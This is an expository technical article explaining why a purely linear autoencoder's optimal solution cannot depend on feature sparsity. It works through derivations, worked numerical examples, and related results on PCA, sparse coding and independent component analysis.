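# Why feature sparsity cannot matter to a purely linear model

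## The question: can a linear model exploit features that are rarely active?

Neural networks turn each input into lists of numbers, one per layer, and the length of a list is the dimension of that layer. Interpretability researchers, who study what these numbers represent, usually describe them in terms of features, which are properties of the input that can be absent or present to some degree, such as a curve at one spot in an image or a reference to one person in a text. A layer often has to represent more features than it has numbers. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives two examples. ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B, a language model, computes scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary entries from 4,096 numbers.

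Most features are also rare. For instance, very few of the words in a large body of text refer to Martin Luther King. This rarity is central to a popular account of how networks represent so many features. According to this account, a network stores features along overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, and the overlap does little harm because few features are present at once.

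In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on models small enough to inspect by eye. They found superposition in a model with one simple nonlinear step at the end, and none in the same model without that step. This is a little odd given the account above, because the features are equally rare in both cases. If overlap does little harm when features are rare, why doesn't a linear model overlap its features too?

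### Features and their statistics

An input is a vector x of n numbers, x_1 to x_n, and each x_i is one feature. For example, with n = 3, x = (0.5, 0, 0) is an input in which the first feature has strength 0.5 and the other two are absent. A feature's activation probability p is the probability that it is nonzero. A feature with p = 0.1 is active on one input in ten, and a feature with a small p is sparse. Elhage and colleagues instead use the sparsity S, the probability that the feature is zero, so p = 1 − S.

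Their data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise is drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. They call the uniform distribution arbitrary and mention an exponential or a power law as natural alternatives. In the basic experiments, the features are independent and share the same S.

The mean of such a feature is p/2. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is p/3 − p²/4. A feature that is always active (p = 1) has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of about 0.083. At p = 0.1, the mean falls to 0.05 and the variance to about 0.031.

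Covariance extends variance to pairs of features. It is the average product of the two features' deviations from their means, and it is zero when the features are independent. Elhage and colleagues build correlated pairs from features that always switch on together but at unrelated strengths. With p = 0.1, such a pair has covariance 0.0225. If the two features never switch on together, their covariance is −0.0025. Two features that are never negative can therefore have zero covariance only if they are sometimes active together. Two independent features with p = 0.1 are both active on one input in a hundred, on average. The covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair, with the variances on its diagonal.

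### Squeezing three features into two dimensions

An encoder compresses x into a shorter vector h = Wx, where W has m rows and n columns, and the hidden dimension m is smaller than n. Column W_i is the direction of feature i, so a feature with value x_i adds x_i W_i to h. For example, if n = 3 and m = 2, the directions could be W_1 = (1, 0), W_2 = (0, 1) and W_3 = (0.6, 0.8). W_1 and W_2 are at right angles. No third direction in the plane can be at right angles to both, and W_3 overlaps each of them. The input (0.5, 0, 0) becomes h = (0.5, 0).

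A decoder turns h back into n numbers. In general a linear decoder computes x' = V^T h + b, with a matrix V of its own. Elhage and colleagues tie the weights, which means that the decoder reuses the encoder's matrix (V = W), partly so that there is no doubt about which hidden direction stands for which feature. The whole model is then

x' = W^T W x + b.

The vector b is the bias, a constant that the decoder adds to its output for every input. (Strictly speaking, b makes the map affine, but the literature calls it linear.) The bias serves as a guess for any feature that the model does not store. For example, if W_3 were zero, x'_3 would equal b_3 on every input, and the b_3 that minimizes squared error would be the feature's mean, which is 0.05 when p = 0.1.

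Now put W_3 back, leave b at zero and decode the example. The output is (0.5, 0, 0.3). The first two entries are right. The third should be zero, and the 0.3 is interference: the contribution of other features to the reconstruction of a given feature, which arises because their directions overlap. For feature i the reconstruction is

x'_i = |W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i,

where the first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Here W_3 · W_1 = 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

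Training minimises an importance-weighted squared error, Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)², averaged over inputs. The importance I_i is a fixed number that sets how much an error on feature i counts. With importances 1, 0.7 and 0.49, the stray 0.3 in the example adds 0.49 × 0.3², or about 0.044, to the loss on that input. Elhage and colleagues also let importance fall off geometrically, as 0.7^i in runs with n = 20 and m = 5, and as 0.9^i in runs with n = 80 and m = 20.

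"Toy Models of Superposition" compares two models that differ only in the last step. The linear model outputs the vector W^T W x + b. The ReLU-output model applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit) to each entry of that vector, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so −0.3 becomes 0 and 0.3 stays 0.3.

### What counts as superposition

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps that of at least one other and a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. The recovery condition matters here because any three directions in a plane would meet the looser definition of superposition, which is storing more features than there are dimensions. The paper measures accuracy by R-squared, the share of a feature's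 variance that the reconstruction explains. For the feature with p = 0.1 and variance 0.031, an average squared error of 0.0031 gives an R-squared of 0.9.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also contains a shorter criterion, that W^T W has no inverse. It is of no use here because it holds whenever m is smaller than n, even if the model stores m features at right angles and ignores all the others, which is the case one wants to call "no superposition". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) adopts the two-part definition and stresses that its second part depends on which decoders are allowed. The same set of directions can satisfy that part with a nonlinear decoder and fail it with every linear one.

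### Why overlap looks nearly free

Intuitively, if two features are almost never active together, they could interfere with each other on almost no inputs, so giving them overlapping directions should add very little error.

*Alternative models of superposition* (Roe and Goldstein, 2025) considers five independent features, each active on 5% of inputs. About 20% of inputs then have exactly one active feature, and only about 2% have more than one. This ratio grows as features become rarer. Storing an extra feature reduces the error on inputs where that feature is active, which are a share p of the total. If overlap did damage only when two features were active together, the damage would fall on a share p². At p = 0.01, storing the feature would help on one input in a hundred and hurt on one in ten thousand, so any model, linear or otherwise, would seem to benefit from storing it.

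Versions of this reasoning are common. *thoughts on toy models of superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it intuitive that a sparser set of features "would be punished less by interference". *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* says that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs because most features are then zero. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) explains that rare features can share a neighbourhood of directions because "their simultaneous activation is uncommon". To support this, Zhao temporarily sets aside the effect of the nonlinearity, writes the reconstruction as signal plus interference, much as above, and observes that sparsity removes most of the interference terms. Neither step uses a nonlinearity, so if the argument were complete, it would also apply to a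 linear model.

Elhage and colleagues are more careful, though only in a parenthesis. They give two reasons why sparsity makes overlap less harmful: sparse features "are rarely active to interfere with each other", and nonlinear functions can filter out small amounts of noise. The question is whether the first reason helps without the second. The weak point is the "if" in the arithmetic above, because one active feature is enough to cause interference under a linear decoder. The stray 0.3 appeared with no other feature active.

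"Sparse" also has two meanings here. Elhage and colleagues use it for a single feature, to mean the probability that the feature is zero. In the LessWrong post, it describes the extent to which a set of features tend not to activate concurrently, with detectors for dogs, cats and giraffes as the example. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other, because rare features can still always activate together, and common ones can always activate at different times. For independent features, a small p implies both rare activation and rare co-activation, so the intuition is cleanest to test in that case.

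### The answer and its premises

*Toy Models of Superposition* answers this question in passing. Elhage and colleagues also train a linear model in their first experiment, and they write that "if optimized well enough, the linear model solution does not depend on sparsity level". They do not derive this claim. To explain why linear models avoid superposition, they later point to principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, and adapt a loss formula from earlier work on linear networks. But that formula assumes Gaussian inputs. A Gaussian variable is essentially never exactly zero, so the formula does not account for sparsity and cannot be used to determine what happens when sparsity changes.

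"Solution" here has to mean the matrix W^T W. The matrix W itself is never unique, since rotating the hidden space changes W but not the outputs. The bias does change with sparsity. For a feature that the model drops, the best b_i is the mean, p/2, which falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as p falls from 1 to 0.1.

With that correction, the remark is true. The expected squared error of a linear encoder-decoder depends on the data only through the means and covariances of the features. A sparse data set and a dense one with the same means and covariances therefore have the same best linear model, so rare activation alone does not make it better for features to overlap.

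Most of the ingredients are already known. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) treats the link between linear autoencoders and PCA as well known. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, restate it for one hidden unit and any data distribution. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, come closest to the question. They find that, for independent features with values symmetric about zero, p only multiplies the part of the linear objective that depends on W. They make this point in an aside, which does not list the five conditions under which it holds.

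1. The model is linear. Nothing between x and x' clips or bends a value. With a ReLU at the end, sparsity does affect the best solution.

2. The loss is squared error, and its weights stay the same from one input to the next. Roe and Goldstein give this up by scoring only one target feature per input, and their model then gives directions to 100 features in two dimensions with no nonlinearity in the network.

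3. The covariance matrix stays fixed, up to an overall scale, as the features become rarer. In the toy data it does, because all features share one p: every variance is p/3 − p²/4 and every covariance is zero. Make just one feature rarer, from p = 0.1 to p = 0.01, and its variance drops about ninefold while the others stay put, which can be enough to change which features the best model stores.

4. The features are uncorrelated. The dependence on means and covariances alone holds without this premise. It comes in for the further result that the best linear model stores the m features with the largest product of importance and variance, at right angles, and drops the rest. Correlated features are another matter: Prieto and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder on twelve features whose correlations run in a cycle, and with few hidden dimensions its weights arranged all twelve in a circle.

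5. The data are unlimited, and training actually reaches the minimum. The result concerns the expected error, and a finite sample can misrepresent rare features badly. In a thousand examples, a feature with p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing at all.

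## Why expected squared error depends only on means and covariances

On any input, the error of a linear model is a weighted sum of the feature values plus a constant. Squaring that error to get the loss gives terms that contain at most two feature values multiplied together. The means and covariances of the features determine the average of every such term, so they determine the expected loss. The rest of the algebra is mostly keeping track of the importances and the bias.

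### Expanding the error

Substituting the encoder h = Wx into the linear decoder x' = V^T h + b gives

x' = V^T W x + b = Mx + b, with M = V^T W.

M has n rows and n columns, and M_ij is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the reconstruction of feature i. The input passes through m hidden numbers, so the rank of M (the largest number of its rows we can choose so that none is a linear combination of the others) is at most m. With tied weights, M = W^T W. For the three directions used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the rows of M are (1, 0, 0.6), (0, 1, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8, 1). The last row is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so the rank is 2.

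The error is x − x' = (I − M)x − b, where I is the identity matrix. Write A for I − M. Then the error on feature i is

e_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j − b_i.

In the example with b = 0, the errors are e_1 = −0.6x_3, e_2 = −0.8x_3 and e_3 = −0.6x_1 − 0.8x_2. The input (0.5, 0, 0) gives e_3 = −0.3, which is the stray 0.3 from before. Squaring the general expression gives

e_i² = Σ_j Σ_k A_ij A_ik x_j x_k − 2b_i Σ_j A_ij x_j + b_i².

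Now average over inputs, writing E[·] for the average and μ_j for the mean of feature j. The weights and the bias are the same on every input, so the averaging touches only the features:

E[e_i²] = Σ_j Σ_k A_ij A_ik E[x_j x_k] − 2b_i Σ_j A_ij μ_j + b_i².

The data now appear only as μ_j and E[x_j x_k] = C_jk + μ_j μ_k, where C is the covariance matrix. The expected squared error therefore depends only on the means and covariances. Once these are fixed, other properties of the distribution, such as the probability that a feature is exactly zero, have no further effect. The features can be dependent and even correlated, but their variances must be finite, which is not true of some power laws.

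### The best bias

Replacing E[x_j x_k] by C_jk + μ_j μ_k and collecting terms gives a more useful form:

E[e_i²] = Σ_j Σ_k A_ij A_ik C_jk + (Σ_j A_ij μ_j − b_i)².

The first term is the variance of the error and the second is the square of its average. The bias occurs only in the second term, which cannot be negative, so the best bias makes it zero:

b = (I − M)μ.

The importances drop out because they only multiply a term that is now zero. Prieto and colleagues give the same formula for tied weights and observe that the model then effectively works on features with their means subtracted (centred features).

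In the example with p = 0.1, every mean is 0.05 and the best bias is (−0.03, −0.04, −0.07). The third feature adds 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 to the first reconstruction on average, and the bias takes it off again. It can do this only on average, since b is the same whether or not the third feature is active. (A model without a bias cannot remove the means at all, and its loss depends on the second-moment matrix instead of C.)

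What remains is to multiply each feature's expected squared error by its importance I_i and add up. If D is the diagonal matrix with the importances on its diagonal, the loss at the best bias is

L(M) = trace(D (I − M) C (I − M)^T),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The product (I − M) C (I − M)^T is the covariance matrix of the errors. Its diagonal holds the error variance of each feature, and D weights them.

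Versions of this formula are common. Shi and colleagues state it for mean-zero features, without importances, and allow random noise in the hidden layer that is independent of the features. This noise adds a term that depends on the noise only through its covariance matrix. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) takes M to be an orthogonal projection, which leaves vectors in an m-dimensional subspace unchanged and sends vectors at right angles to it to zero. With equal importances, the loss is then trace((I − M)C). The paper uses this case as a tractable stand-in for sparse autoencoders, which are nonlinear networks that researchers train to extract features from another model's activations. These autoencoders can become outdated when that model changes. The paper notes that in the linear setting, adapting to new activations means adapting the subspace. By the trace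 formula, a linear autoencoder has nothing to adapt to if the new activations have the same means and covariances as the old ones, however much sparser they have become.

### More linear layers, and the route to the minimum

Adding more linear layers does not help. Three layers compute W_3(W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3, which multiplies out to W_3 W_2 W_1 x plus a constant vector. This is Mx + b again, and the rank of M is at most the width of the narrowest layer. Elhage and colleagues remark, about earlier work on deep linear networks, that such a network is ultimately a linear function, although the way it learns can be complex.

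The complexity is also the same for any two data sets with matching means and covariances, so the expected loss is the same function of the weights and biases, with the same gradient and the same lowest point. Gradient descent on the expected loss, started from the same weights and biases, therefore follows the same path on a sparse data set as on a dense one with matching means and covariances.

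Training may not be easy, because the limit on the rank of M makes the problem non-convex, even though the map is linear and the error is squared. Convexity would guarantee that every local minimum is also a global one. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) lists the belief that the problem is convex among the misconceptions about linear autoencoders. For example, the matrix that keeps only feature 1 and the matrix that keeps only feature 2 both have rank 1, but their average, which keeps half of each, has rank 2. A model with one hidden dimension can therefore reach either matrix but not their average. The problem does become convex if one holds the encoder or the decoder fixed and trains only the other.

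With equal importances, the best M projects onto the m directions along which the data vary most. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) restates this result and notes that training on reconstruction error finds the subspace these directions span but not the individual directions, because the loss depends on the encoder and decoder only through their product. Penalizing the size of the weights changes this, since the penalty depends on the two matrices separately. But the penalty doesn't contain x, so the data still affect the total loss only through their means and covariances.

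### Three distributions with the same loss

Three very different distributions for a single feature show how much the formula ignores. All of them have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A standard Gaussian, which is essentially never zero.
- A fair coin that gives +1 or −1, which is never zero and always has the same size.
- A sparse feature that is 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise +10 or −10, with equal chances. Its variance is 0.01 × 10² = 1.

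The Gaussian, the coin and the sparse feature differ in kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance. The Gaussian has kurtosis 3. The coin has kurtosis 1, because its fourth power is always 1. The sparse feature has kurtosis 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100.

Suppose now that three independent features all follow one of these distributions. Keep the M with the overlapping directions and the importances 1, 0.7 and 0.49. The means are zero, so the best bias is zero. The weighted squared error on an input x is

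0.36x_3² + 0.7 × 0.64x_3² + 0.49(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2)²,

or 0.808x_3² + 0.49(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2)². The covariance matrix is the identity in all three cases, and the trace formula gives 0.808 + 0.49 × (0.36 + 0.64) = 1.298. One can also compute the loss directly in each case without using the formula.

With Gaussian features, 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 is Gaussian with variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the average is 0.808 + 0.49 = 1.298.

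With coins, x_3² is always 1. The sum 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 is ±1.4 when the first two coins agree and ±0.2 when they differ. The loss is therefore 0.808 + 0.49 × 1.96 = 1.7684 on half the inputs and 0.808 + 0.49 × 0.04 = 0.8276 on the other half, for an average of 1.298.

In the sparse case, all three features are zero on 0.99³, or about 97%, of inputs, and the loss there is zero. If only the first feature is active, the loss is 0.49 × 0.36 × 100 = 17.64. If only the second is active, it is 31.36, and if only the third is, 80.8. Each of these events has probability 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.009801, so together they contribute 129.8 × 0.009801, or about 1.2722, to the expected loss. Inputs with exactly two active features contribute about 0.0257, and inputs with all three active contribute 0.0001. The total is again 1.298.

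| Distribution of each feature | Kurtosis | Loss on single inputs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | anything from 0 upwards | 1.298 |
| +1 or −1 | 1 | 0.83 or 1.77, equally often | 1.298 |
| 0 with probability 0.99, else ±10 | 100 | 0 on 97% of inputs, 1.96 to 176.84 on the rest | 1.298 |

On the sparse data, the model has zero error on 97% of inputs and a large error on the other 3%, which average to exactly the same expected loss as on the other two data sets. The three expected losses would also agree for any other M of any rank, so all linear models rank in the same order on the three data sets. The expected loss would still be the same if the data mixed the three distributions, with the first feature Gaussian, the second a coin flip and the third sparse.

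The spread of the loss from input to input does differ greatly among the three cases. It depends on fourth powers of the features and matters when a model learns from a limited sample.

### The toy-model data

The sparse feature above keeps its variance because its active values are large. Elhage and colleagues do not make the active values of rarer features larger, so those features vary less. The covariance matrix therefore changes with sparsity, and the argument needs one more step.

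The mean square of a uniform variable between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so a feature with mean p/2 has mean square p/3. This gives the variance stated earlier:

v = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

This falls from 0.0833 at p = 1 to 0.000333 at p = 0.001, a factor of 250. But the features are independent and share the same p, so the covariance matrix is always v times the identity, and the loss becomes

L(M) = v × trace(D (I − M)(I − M)^T).

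The trace does not depend on p, so changing the sparsity multiplies the loss of every M by the same factor and does not change which M is best. Elhage and colleagues use the same reasoning for importances, noting that scaling all of them by one factor scales the loss without changing the optimal solutions.

The overlapping M from the example has a loss of 1.298v. A model that stores the first two features at right angles and drops the third has a loss of 0.49v, because it outputs features 1 and 2 exactly and the mean for feature 3.

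| p | Variance v | Kurtosis of a feature | Loss with overlapping directions | Loss with the third feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 1.8 | 0.108 | 0.0408 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 16 | 0.0400 | 0.0151 |
| 0.01 | 0.00331 | 178 | 0.00429 | 0.00162 |
| 0.001 | 0.000333 | 1,798 | 0.000432 | 0.000163 |

Each feature's kurtosis is a thousand times as large in the bottom row as in the top row, but the overlapping arrangement has 2.65 times the expected squared error of the other arrangement in every row.

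In the symmetric setting of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, the common factor is exactly proportional to p. With tied weights and equal importances, a linear model reduces the loss by pμ_2 × trace(2M − M²) compared with always answering zero, where μ_2 is the average square of an active feature. The trace is at most m for every p.

A common factor in the reconstruction error leaves the solution unchanged only if the loss has no other terms. Suppose that training also adds a weight penalty of λ|W_i|² for each feature, with λ = 0.0005. Let s = |W_i|². For a single feature with importance 1, variance v and a dimension to itself, the total loss is v(1 − s)² + λs. The minimum is at s = 1 − λ/(2v). At p = 1 this is 0.997, so the model stores the feature almost perfectly. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.25. With a fixed penalty, the solution does depend on sparsity, but only because sparsity reduces the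 variance. A dense feature with a variance of 0.000333 would also give s ≈ 0.25.

The factor v also affects how long training takes. With the bias kept at its best value, the gradient with respect to W is 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 1, so plain gradient descent with a fixed step size would need about 250 times as many steps. Elhage and colleagues require the linear model to be "optimized well enough", and this slowdown is one reason it might not be.

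### What covariance leaves out

Kurtosis roughly measures how rarely a feature is active. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and is then equally likely to be +a or −a, its variance is pa² and its average fourth power is pa⁴. Its kurtosis is therefore pa⁴/(pa²)² = 1/p, regardless of a. A linear model's squared error contains no fourth powers, so it cannot depend on kurtosis.

If the error contains squares of features, the squared error contains fourth powers, so its expected value can depend on more than means and covariances. Shi and colleagues review a quadratic toy model by Scherlis and colleagues that has this property, with independent, centred features of variance 1. Features of intermediate importance can share dimensions at the optimum if the kurtosis is above the Gaussian value of 3. When it is below 3, in the regime analysed, each feature gets either a whole dimension or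 none.

Vision researchers made the same distinction in the 1990s, when they asked why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular orientations. One possible explanation was that the visual system compresses images as PCA does. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, called this a "compact" code, which represents the input with fewer cells at the smallest root-mean-square error. A linear autoencoder with equal importances has the same objective. Field argued that compact coding could not account for the cells and proposed sparse distributed coding instead. Such a code does not reduce the number of dimensions. All cells are equally likely to respond across the whole range of images, but each has a low probability of responding to any one image. Field took high kurtosis as the sign of such a code. In measurements on 55 natural scenes, kurtosis peaked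 when the code's bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual pathway.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, attributed PCA's failure to the statistics it uses. Linear Hebbian learning, a family of rules that strengthen connections between units that are active together, can perform PCA, but it learns only from linear correlations between pairs of pixels. To show what these correlations miss, Olshausen and Field took an image of squiggly lines and, by flipping bits, made new images that reproduced its statistics for all pairs of pixels within a radius of eight. The new images contained no lines, but the lines came back when they matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks of pixels instead. Each pixel had only two possible values, and for two such pixels the means and the covariance determine the whole joint distribution. The images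 matched on pairs therefore preserved exactly the kind of information that a linear autoencoder uses.

Their own method keeps the squared error and adds a second term. It describes an image as a weighted sum of basis functions, with coefficients a_i, and minimises

(squared reconstruction error) + λ Σ_i S(a_i/σ_i),

where σ_i² is the average of a_i² and S is a function such as |x| or log(1 + x²). Dividing by σ_i means that the method cannot lower the penalty just by making the coefficients smaller across the board. Only the shape of their distribution counts. The three distributions of the matched example all have σ = 1, and with S(x) = |x| the average penalty is 1 for the coin, about 0.80 for the Gaussian and 0.1 for the sparse feature. So this term separates precisely the cases that a linear model's expected squared error cannot tell apart.

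Trained on 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes, the method produced 144 basis functions, most of them localised and oriented like the cortical cells. Principal components of similar patches were spread over the whole patch, and most resembled no known cell. The decoder is linear, because the image is a weighted sum of the basis functions. The nonlinearity is in the encoding, where the coefficients are found iteratively, subject to the penalty. The following year, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied codes with more elements than the effective dimension of the input, whose basis functions necessarily overlap.

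Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear map but drops the squared error. It looks for linear filters whose outputs are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, explain why covariance is not enough to find such filters. Many different sets of filters make the outputs uncorrelated with variance 1, and rotating the outputs of any one set gives another. The covariance matrix of the outputs is the identity for all of these sets, so it can't be used to choose between them. Gaussian data is the exception, because its mean and covariance determine the whole distribution.

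Bell and Sejnowski chose between the filters by passing the outputs through an S-shaped function and maximising their joint entropy, a measure of how evenly the results spread out. They trained on 17,595 patches from four natural scenes, and most of the resulting filters were local, oriented edge detectors. The average kurtosis of the outputs was 13.0, compared with 6.7 for PCA filters and 7.5 for symmetric filters that also remove all correlations. (The paper gives 10.04, 3.74 and 4.5 because it subtracts 3 so that a Gaussian scores zero.) All three sets of filters fit the covariance of the images equally well.

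It is less clear how much there is to gain from this extra structure in natural images. According to *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009), some earlier studies found the higher-order correlations generally insignificant, while others reported that ICA removed more than twice as much redundancy as covariance-based methods.

In a recent model, Conde Mendes and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by constructing data with a direction that cannot be detected from the covariance. Their high-dimensional data consist of noise plus two fixed directions, whose strengths vary from sample to sample. The first direction has extra variance, so PCA can find it. They rescale the data along the second so that its variance matches that of the noise, and they make the two strengths uncorrelated but dependent. For instance, if the first strength is a standard Gaussian z, the second could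 be z² − 1, which depends entirely on z but has zero covariance with it. A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit recovers the first direction but learns nothing about the second. With a suitable nonlinearity on the hidden unit, it can recover both.

The suitable nonlinearity depends on which moment carries the dependence. According to their analysis, a ReLU can detect the second direction when the average of (first strength)² × (second strength) is nonzero, as it is for z and z² − 1. If the dependence appears only with the cube of the first strength, the S-shaped function tanh detects it but a ReLU does not. The linear autoencoder has the lower reconstruction error on new data, even though it misses half of the hidden structure.

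## Why the best linear model keeps the top features at right angles

When the features are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix C is diagonal, and finding the best linear model takes only a little algebra. Write v_j for the variance of feature j. The loss at the best bias is then

L(M) = Σ_i Σ_j I_i v_j (δ_ij − M_ij)²,

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. If M could be any matrix, the identity would make every term zero. But the identity has rank n, and the rank of M is at most m. The best linear model is therefore the matrix of rank m that comes closest to the identity, once each entry has its proper weight.

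### The nearest matrix of rank m

Each term of the loss has two weights. I_i is the importance of the feature whose reconstruction is wrong, and v_j is the variance of the feature that causes the error. Both can be absorbed into the matrices. Let K_ij = √(I_i v_j) M_ij, and let T be the diagonal matrix with entries √(I_i v_i). Then

L = Σ_i Σ_j (T_ij − K_ij)².

Multiplying the rows and columns of a matrix by positive numbers does not change its rank, so K also has rank at most m. The problem is now to find the matrix of rank m whose entries are closest to those of T in total squared difference.

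The Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 solves this problem for any matrix T, and *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* uses it for the same purpose. The nearest matrix of rank m keeps the m largest singular values of T and sets the rest to zero. The singular values of a diagonal matrix with positive entries are those entries, so the best K keeps the m largest entries of T and is zero everywhere else.

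Undoing the scaling turns each entry that K keeps into 1. The best M therefore has M_ii = 1 for the m features with the largest product I_i v_i, and all its other entries, including those off the diagonal, are 0. Its loss is the sum of I_i v_i over the features it drops. The best bias, (I − M)μ, is 0 for each feature the model keeps and the feature's mean for each one it drops.

With tied weights, M_ij is the dot product W_i · W_j, so the entries of M determine the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them. The vectors for the top m features have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the vectors for all other features are zero.

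In the earlier example with importances 1, 0.7 and 0.49 and equal variances v, the best model with m = 2 drops the third feature and has a loss of 0.49v. If the third feature had three times the variance of the others, its importance times its variance would be 1.47v, the largest of the three, and the best model would drop the second feature instead.

The activation probability p affects this solution only through the variances, so if all features share the same p, importance alone determines the ranking.

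For general data and equal importances, the best M projects onto the m directions along which the data vary most, which are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle point rather than another minimum. For uncorrelated features with different variances, the leading eigenvectors are the axes of the features with the largest variances. The result extends to unequal importances because multiplying each feature by √I_i turns the weighted error into an ordinary one and changes the feature's variance from v_i to I_i v_i.

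Baldi and Hornik state the theorem for a finite set of training patterns and assume nothing about how those patterns are distributed. Their main conditions are that the covariance matrix is invertible and has distinct eigenvalues. A sparse data set can meet both conditions, so the theorem covers sparse data.

### Right angles depend on the decoder

The argument determines M, but an untied model can split M between its encoder and decoder in many ways. Take the three-feature example again, and let the encoder use

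W_1 = (1, 0), W_2 = (0.6, 0.8), W_3 = (0, 0),

while the decoder uses

V_1 = (1, −0.75), V_2 = (0, 1.25), V_3 = (0, 0).

The hidden vector is h = (x_1 + 0.6x_2, 0.8x_2). The first output is V_1 · h = x_1 + 0.6x_2 − 0.6x_2 = x_1, and the second is 1.25 × 0.8x_2 = x_2. The model recovers both features exactly and has the minimum loss of 0.49v, even though W_1 and W_2 are not at right angles.

Taken literally, the definition by Prieto and colleagues puts these two features in linear superposition, their term for superposed features that a linear decoder can recover. But with only two features in two dimensions, the overlap saves no space. Giving the third feature a nonzero encoder direction would also raise the loss. At the optimum, W_3 must be at right angles to both V_1 and V_2, which span the plane, so W_3 must be zero. So with distinct products I_i v_i, an untied model also stores only m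 features, but their directions need not be at right angles.

Because of this freedom, Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end at a fairly random-looking split, with the work spread evenly over the hidden units. They considered this the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the link to PCA.

A small penalty on the squared weights removes most of the freedom in choosing them. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* proves that, with equal importances, this penalty makes the encoder and decoder transposes of each other wherever the gradient is zero. The hidden space can then only be rotated or reflected, which leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. *PCAE* (2026) adds that penalizing different hidden units by different amounts removes even the rotations and recovers the principal directions in order.

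### Feature benefit and interference

For tied weights and equal variances, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as two competing terms:

L ∼ Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)².

The first term is called feature benefit. It equals I_i for a feature with no direction, falls to zero as |W_i| approaches 1, and rises again when |W_i| exceeds 1, because the model's output for the feature is then too large.

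The second term is interference. Its weight is I_j because activating feature i makes the reconstruction of feature j less accurate. Each overlapping pair appears in the sum twice, since each feature interferes with the other.

For the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the first term is zero because all three have length 1. The overlap of 0.6 between features 1 and 3 contributes (1 + 0.49) × 0.36, and the overlap of 0.8 between features 2 and 3 contributes (0.7 + 0.49) × 0.64. The total is 1.298, which matches the result of the trace formula.

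Elhage and colleagues adapted this expression from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which works out how the weights of deep linear networks change during training, including long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error. The adapted version uses the tied map W^T W and has no bias. It still assumes Gaussian inputs, so it does not by itself cover sparse ones.

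Substituting M_ij = W_i · W_j and v_j = v into the double sum at the start of this section gives v times the two-term expression. The terms with i = j are the feature benefit, and the rest are the interference. This step requires uncorrelated features with equal variances, and the best bias to account for the means, but the features need not be Gaussian. Both terms carry the same factor v, so making all the features rarer together cannot change their relative weight.

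Two features competing for one dimension show how the terms trade off. Suppose a model stores a feature with importance 0.49 and drops one with importance 0.7. To swap them gradually, place both along the same hidden direction, with lengths cos θ and sin θ. At θ = 0 the model stores only the less important feature, and at θ = 90° only the more important one. Adding up the two terms for this pair gives

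L = v(0.49 sin²θ + 0.7 cos²θ).

The loss falls from 0.7v at the start to 0.595v at 45° and 0.49v at the end. The two features overlap in between, so a linear model can pass through overlapping arrangements while it trains. But the loss there is a weighted average of the losses at the two ends, so it is never below the smaller of them, 0.49v.

This path starts at one of the theorem's saddle points. With n = 20 and m = 5, there are 15,504 ways to choose which five features to store at right angles, and the gradient is zero for every choice. If the importances all differ, a swap like this one lowers the loss for any choice other than the top five.

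### The toy-model experiment

In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues used n = 20 features, m = 5 hidden dimensions and importances I_i = 0.7^i. They trained a linear model and several ReLU-output models on data of different sparsity, then examined each model's W^T W matrix and bias b.

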